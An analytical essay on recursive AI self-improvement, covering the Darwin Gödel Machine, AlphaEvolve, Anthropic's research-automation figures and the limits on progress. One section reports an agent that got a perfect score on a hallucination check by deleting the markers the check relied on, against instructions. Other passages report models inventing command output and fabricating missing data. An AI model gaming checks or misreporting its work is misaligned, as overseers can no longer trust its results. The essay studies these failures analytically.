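Programmers have experimented with one simple kind of self-improvement since the 1960s. A compiler is a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a computer can run, and it can translate its own code. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used this example in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Suppose a programmer writes a compiler that produces fast programs, but has only a poor old compiler to translate it with. The translated compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly. If she uses it to translate its own code, she gets a compiler that also runs fast. Another round changes nothing, because the same code produces the same translation. To improve it further, someone has to write a better compiler. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker,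 Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes Chiang's conclusion that the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more we scrutinise its assumptions.

A cleverer compiler, like Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code, could improve more than once, but each gain would be smaller than the last. If each gain is k times the one before and k is less than 1, the total never passes the first gain divided by 1 − k. For example, if the first gain is 20 per cent and k is one fifth, the limit is 25 per cent. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

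A compiler has a small k because it can change how fast a program runs but not what it does. A system that looks for new designs and tests them doesn't have this restriction. Douglas Lenat wrote such a system, Eurisko, before he started Cyc. It could change its own rules of thumb, including the rules for changing rules, and in 1981 it designed the fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. But it eventually stopped finding useful new rules, even though Lenat weeded out bad ones. Eurisko had little basis for choosing which changes to try. Language models made this kind of search more promising because they are trained on a great deal of human code and can estimate which changes are worth trying.

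### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. Their system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model together with the code that gives it tools and instructions. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the tools let it run commands and edit files. The system then repeats these steps:

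1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries to solve 10 programming problems. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
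5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in published software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. The best agent could view and change single lines instead of overwriting whole files, and it made several attempts at a problem and chose the best. Two of its ancestors had scored worse than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both and ended the lineage that led to the best agent.

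The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and progress quickly tapered off. This comparison is the best evidence in the experiment that the improvement was recursive, since the improved agents found changes that the original one missed. Another version had no archive, so each agent replaced its parent, and one bad change made all later progress harder.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. On the 50 problems used in the search, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent. Picking the best of many agents on such a short test favours the lucky ones. An agent that can solve 31 per cent of Polyglot problems will typically score about 6.5 points too high or too low on a sample of 50, so the gap of about 7 points between the two final scores is unsurprising.

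Most of the gain was still real. When the researchers ran the best SWE-bench agent's code with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the problems, while the original agent's code solved 19 per cent with the same model. The best agent also solved 28.9 per cent of the Polyglot problems, which had not been used to develop it. SWE-bench problems had probably appeared in the models' training data, but this would have helped the original agent as much as the best one.

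The system never changed the language model itself. Retraining a model costs far more than editing the code around it, and the researchers left it for later work. The tests and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive also stayed fixed. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, had asked whether a self-improving system needs some parts that never change, like the stretches of DNA that many related species share, and the researchers designed this system with such parts.

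Researchers have since relaxed some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. This makes sense because an agent that programs well may not be the best at improving agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. They still need a way to determine whether the new procedure is better than the old one.

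### A perfect score for the wrong reason

The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced a clear example of an agent that passed its test without doing the task. The researchers had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when given a very long record, sometimes wrote the result of a command it had never run. In one case it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run none.

The system had 150 rounds to stop the model from imitating tool use in its text instead of using the tools. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code put a special marker in the record. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, that counted as imitation and the agent lost points. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, after its ancestors had tried methods such as detecting invented results and deleting them. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two changes because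 it had stopped recording the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check found none, even though the fault remained.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents. Hiding it made this kind of gaming less common but didn't prevent it, as the theorems about gates would suggest. The agent could do this by removing a few lines, without constructing a program that refers to its own judge. A person could see what had happened by reading those lines, but that would be much harder with thousands of changes a day.

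### AlphaEvolve

Also in May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presented a general-purpose system that searches for better algorithms. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person supplies instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator that scores each new version. Two of Google's Gemini models then propose changes, a fast one that produces many ideas and a stronger one that produces fewer but better ones. The evaluator runs the changed programs, and the best correct ones go into a database that supplies the models' next starting points.

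By Google's own figures, a new rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in training a language model. This made that piece of code 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it had sped up the training of its own successors, as Good's argument requires.

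The effect was small because the code accounted for only a small share of the training time. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With s = 1.23 and a total saving of 1 per cent, p is about 5 per cent. Even if this code had taken no time at all, training would have been only about 5 per cent shorter. Halving the training time through separate savings of 1 per cent would take about 69 of them. AlphaEvolve does make such savings cheaper to find, since Google DeepMind reports that it reduced this kind of work from weeks of expert effort to days of automatic experiments.

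Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known answer about three quarters of the time and improved on it in about a fifth of cases. In one result, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 that a 1969 method needs. All these problems were suitable because a program could measure how good an answer was.

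AlphaEvolve's searches did not change the Gemini models, and people chose the problems, wrote the evaluators and put the results to use. Yampolskiy would call this "indirect" recursive improvement, because people and programs together build the next system. Human involvement doesn't determine how fast the process can go. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* points out that recursive improvement can run through a whole research organisation, with no single program that rewrites itself. The important question is whether the gains from one round increase the ability to make gains in the next.

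### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic has published several self-reported figures about the use of its Claude models in its own research. In one task, which is to speed up code for training an AI model, Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Running time is a reliable measure of success on this task, but, as with AlphaEvolve's matrix code, a large gain on one piece of work may barely shorten a whole research project.

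By May 2026 Claude was also writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, repeats this figure but treats the company's account as a starting point for discussion, not as evidence. A later measure is closer to what Good had in mind because it concerns who is in charge of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of its AI research in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, still under human supervision. The company used its own models to make these ratings, so it would help if outsiders repeated them.

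A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is fast, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The two findings are compatible because a large share of the work doesn't by itself imply a large acceleration. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly, the research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast by Amdahl's law. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The real relation is more complicated, since a model may also do work that nobody would otherwise have done.

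In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In terms of the compiler example, k was below 1. This finding doesn't set a permanent limit, and a loop with k below 1 can still produce a lot of progress. A first gain of 10 per cent grows to 20 per cent in total if k is 0.5, and to 100 per cent if k is 0.9. A loop could therefore greatly affect the pace of research before it could sustain itself. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic wrote that summer that nobody had yet built a recursively self-improving system, though such systems "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

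### Research that no program can mark

Training code and matrix multiplication are easy to score, but much of AI research consists of deciding what an experiment means and whether it answers an interesting question. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues examined this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge harshly when someone else answers their question. Still, the study separates engineering ability from research judgment, which the figures for code combine.

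Larger tests described by Chen and colleagues show why the difference is easy to miss. In one, called ResearchArena, coding agents carried out whole research projects and wrote papers on them. Automatic reviewers who read only the papers scored the best agent's work about the same as an average human submission to a leading conference. When reviewers also looked at the code and data, they found those scores too high. Another test gave seven leading models tasks where the only right answer was to admit that the task could not be done, and they failed in 34.2 per cent of cases. When the necessary data were missing, all seven models made some up, and only some disclosed this.

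If a laboratory used such papers to decide how to train its next model, it would be relying on invented results. More agents would make this worse, because writing a paper now takes little effort, while checking one properly still takes an expert's time.

The survey also reports a contrary result, in which the system A-Evolve-Training ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights, without human help, in four rounds over several weeks. It proposed changes to the data and methods, started the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep. Its model came eighth out of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry.

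Midway through the run, new versions stopped improving on the outside leaderboard even though they kept setting records on the system's internal test. The system detected this and began to treat unusually high internal scores as a warning. So a program can sometimes detect that its measured score has drifted from the true one, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination check failed to do. But this system could do so only because it had a second score to compare with the first. People had chosen the objective and the range of changes the system could try.

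Chen and colleagues rank the available checks by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's evaluation of its own work, and find that self-improvement has gone furthest where the checks are strongest. An earlier study they cite found that, without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. This fits the argument that a model needs an external signal to improve.

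### Computing power and slow experiments

Even with a good test, a system has to wait for the results. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a considerable amount in model fees, but produced only 80 new agents. The researchers could not say whether a longer run would have brought further improvement. They thought further progress would need better reasoning and more efficient use of computing power.

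A project from August 2026 shows how waiting for results slows a search. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve (2026)* concerns ω, the exponent in the roughly n^ω steps needed to multiply two n × n tables when n is very large. The method taught in schools gives an exponent of 3, and mathematicians have been lowering the upper bound on ω since 1969. AlphaEvolve changed the program that searches for better bounds, and each version then ran for about five hours on one graphics processor. Running a hundred versions one after another would take about three weeks. More processors would help, but each generation must still wait for the previous one's results.

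The project's second check guarded against rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic, which a search could mistake for a better bound. The researchers recalculated the final answer with exact fractions and with logarithms rounded in the safe direction. The result is sound mathematics, but it won't speed up AI training, because the methods behind such bounds only save time on tables far too large for any real computer.

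How much computing power limits self-improvement depends on whether more research effort can make up for a lack of it. Suppose L is the amount of research effort, human or artificial, C is the computing power available for experiments, and both start at 1. If each can replace the other, the pace of progress might be (C + L)/2, and a thousandfold increase in L alone would make progress about 500 times as fast. If researchers need computing power to get anything done, the pace might instead be 2/(1/C + 1/L). The same increase in L would then almost double the pace, and no further increase in L alone could more than double it.

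Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether effort and computing power can replace each other. Chen and colleagues report that one version of their model indicated that they can, while a second version, which accounted for the size of the largest training runs, indicated that they cannot. With so little data, it is not surprising that the answer depends on the model.

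Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that a shortage of computing power may well not slow such an explosion until its late stages. There is some evidence that ideas can save computing power. Chen and colleagues describe LEVI, a program that organised its search for algorithms so well that it could use smaller models without losing discoveries. But the next important advance may not be testable on a small model, since some methods that work well at a small scale fail at a large one.

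### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, thinks these and other frictions will keep progress closer to linear than explosive. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models already help improve models, but doubts that the process will become a closed loop, that each round will bring a larger gain than the last, or that the process will stay as efficient as it grows.

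One of Lambert's reasons is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, while a leading model has to be good at many things at once. A change that raises one score often lowers another. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse elsewhere. Before language models, there was great excitement about programs that would design neural networks automatically, but Lambert, who was a doctoral student then, says they never changed his job.

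Lambert also expects each extra agent to add less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some researchers can keep 30 or 40 busy, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Lambert expects an agent that hands out the tasks to run into the same problem soon, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Zenil and colleagues found that models from one family often make the same errors, which gives his argument some support, though developers could deliberately train agents to differ.

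The last friction Lambert describes is that someone has to decide which projects get the computers. A company that spends billions on research will not let a program allocate all of that money, and its leaders will argue about the rest. Lambert doesn't consider this a large obstacle, and it comes from how companies work rather than from a limit of the machines. A company that feared losing to a rival might let its agents make more of these decisions.

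Lambert's list convincingly explains what slows research now, but it supports his forecast less well because he does not measure how these frictions change as models improve. Automatic network design disappointed people partly because the programs could only adjust settings that someone had listed in advance, whereas a coding agent can write something new. His argument would be stronger if better models turned out to waste as much effort on repetition and coordination as weaker ones do.

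### Choosing what to study

Chen and colleagues agree with Anthropic that people still have to choose the direction of research. Chen and colleagues divide this into two problems. The first is judging whether a proposed project is likely to succeed, which resembles other kinds of checking and should get easier as checks improve. The second is noticing that a question is worth asking. A better evaluator doesn't help with the second problem, because somebody has to think of the question before an evaluator can score any answers.

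Of the observed obstacles, this one is closest to what Dreyfus described in 1965, when he argued that programs could not pick out what is essential in a situation. Denning would probably call it tacit knowledge, but a model could perhaps learn it from records of which projects succeeded. Such records accumulate slowly. If it takes five years to find out whether a research direction was good, a program that picks directions has to wait five years for feedback on each choice. Some researchers have started to formally define an interesting question as one whose study is likely to help us describe what we know more briefly. It is not yet clear that this definition would pick the questions that good scientists pick.

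### Looking for undecidability in the record

Several of the critics' predictions fit these experiments quite well. Gains became harder to find, as Thorstad and Yampolskiy had expected. Programs improved most where they got reliable information from outside, and one raised its measured score without getting better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers also gave up on proof, but not because of Gödel's or Rice's theorems. They explained that a new tool may help one model and confuse another, so its value depends on facts about the model that nobody can write down as axioms.

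None of these works traces a recorded stall to undecidability. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that a system which only revises itself internally stays within the same class of computability, but they describe no actual system that got stuck for this reason. The halting problem hardly arises in practice, because the experimenters set a time limit on every run.

Since such limits may also have hidden some real improvements, the record doesn't rule out that undecidability sometimes held these systems back. To show that it did, someone would have to find good changes that a system missed and then rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a short test, a weak model or too little computing time. A longer test would be the natural first step. If it revealed the missed improvement, the stall was due to limited testing rather than undecidability.
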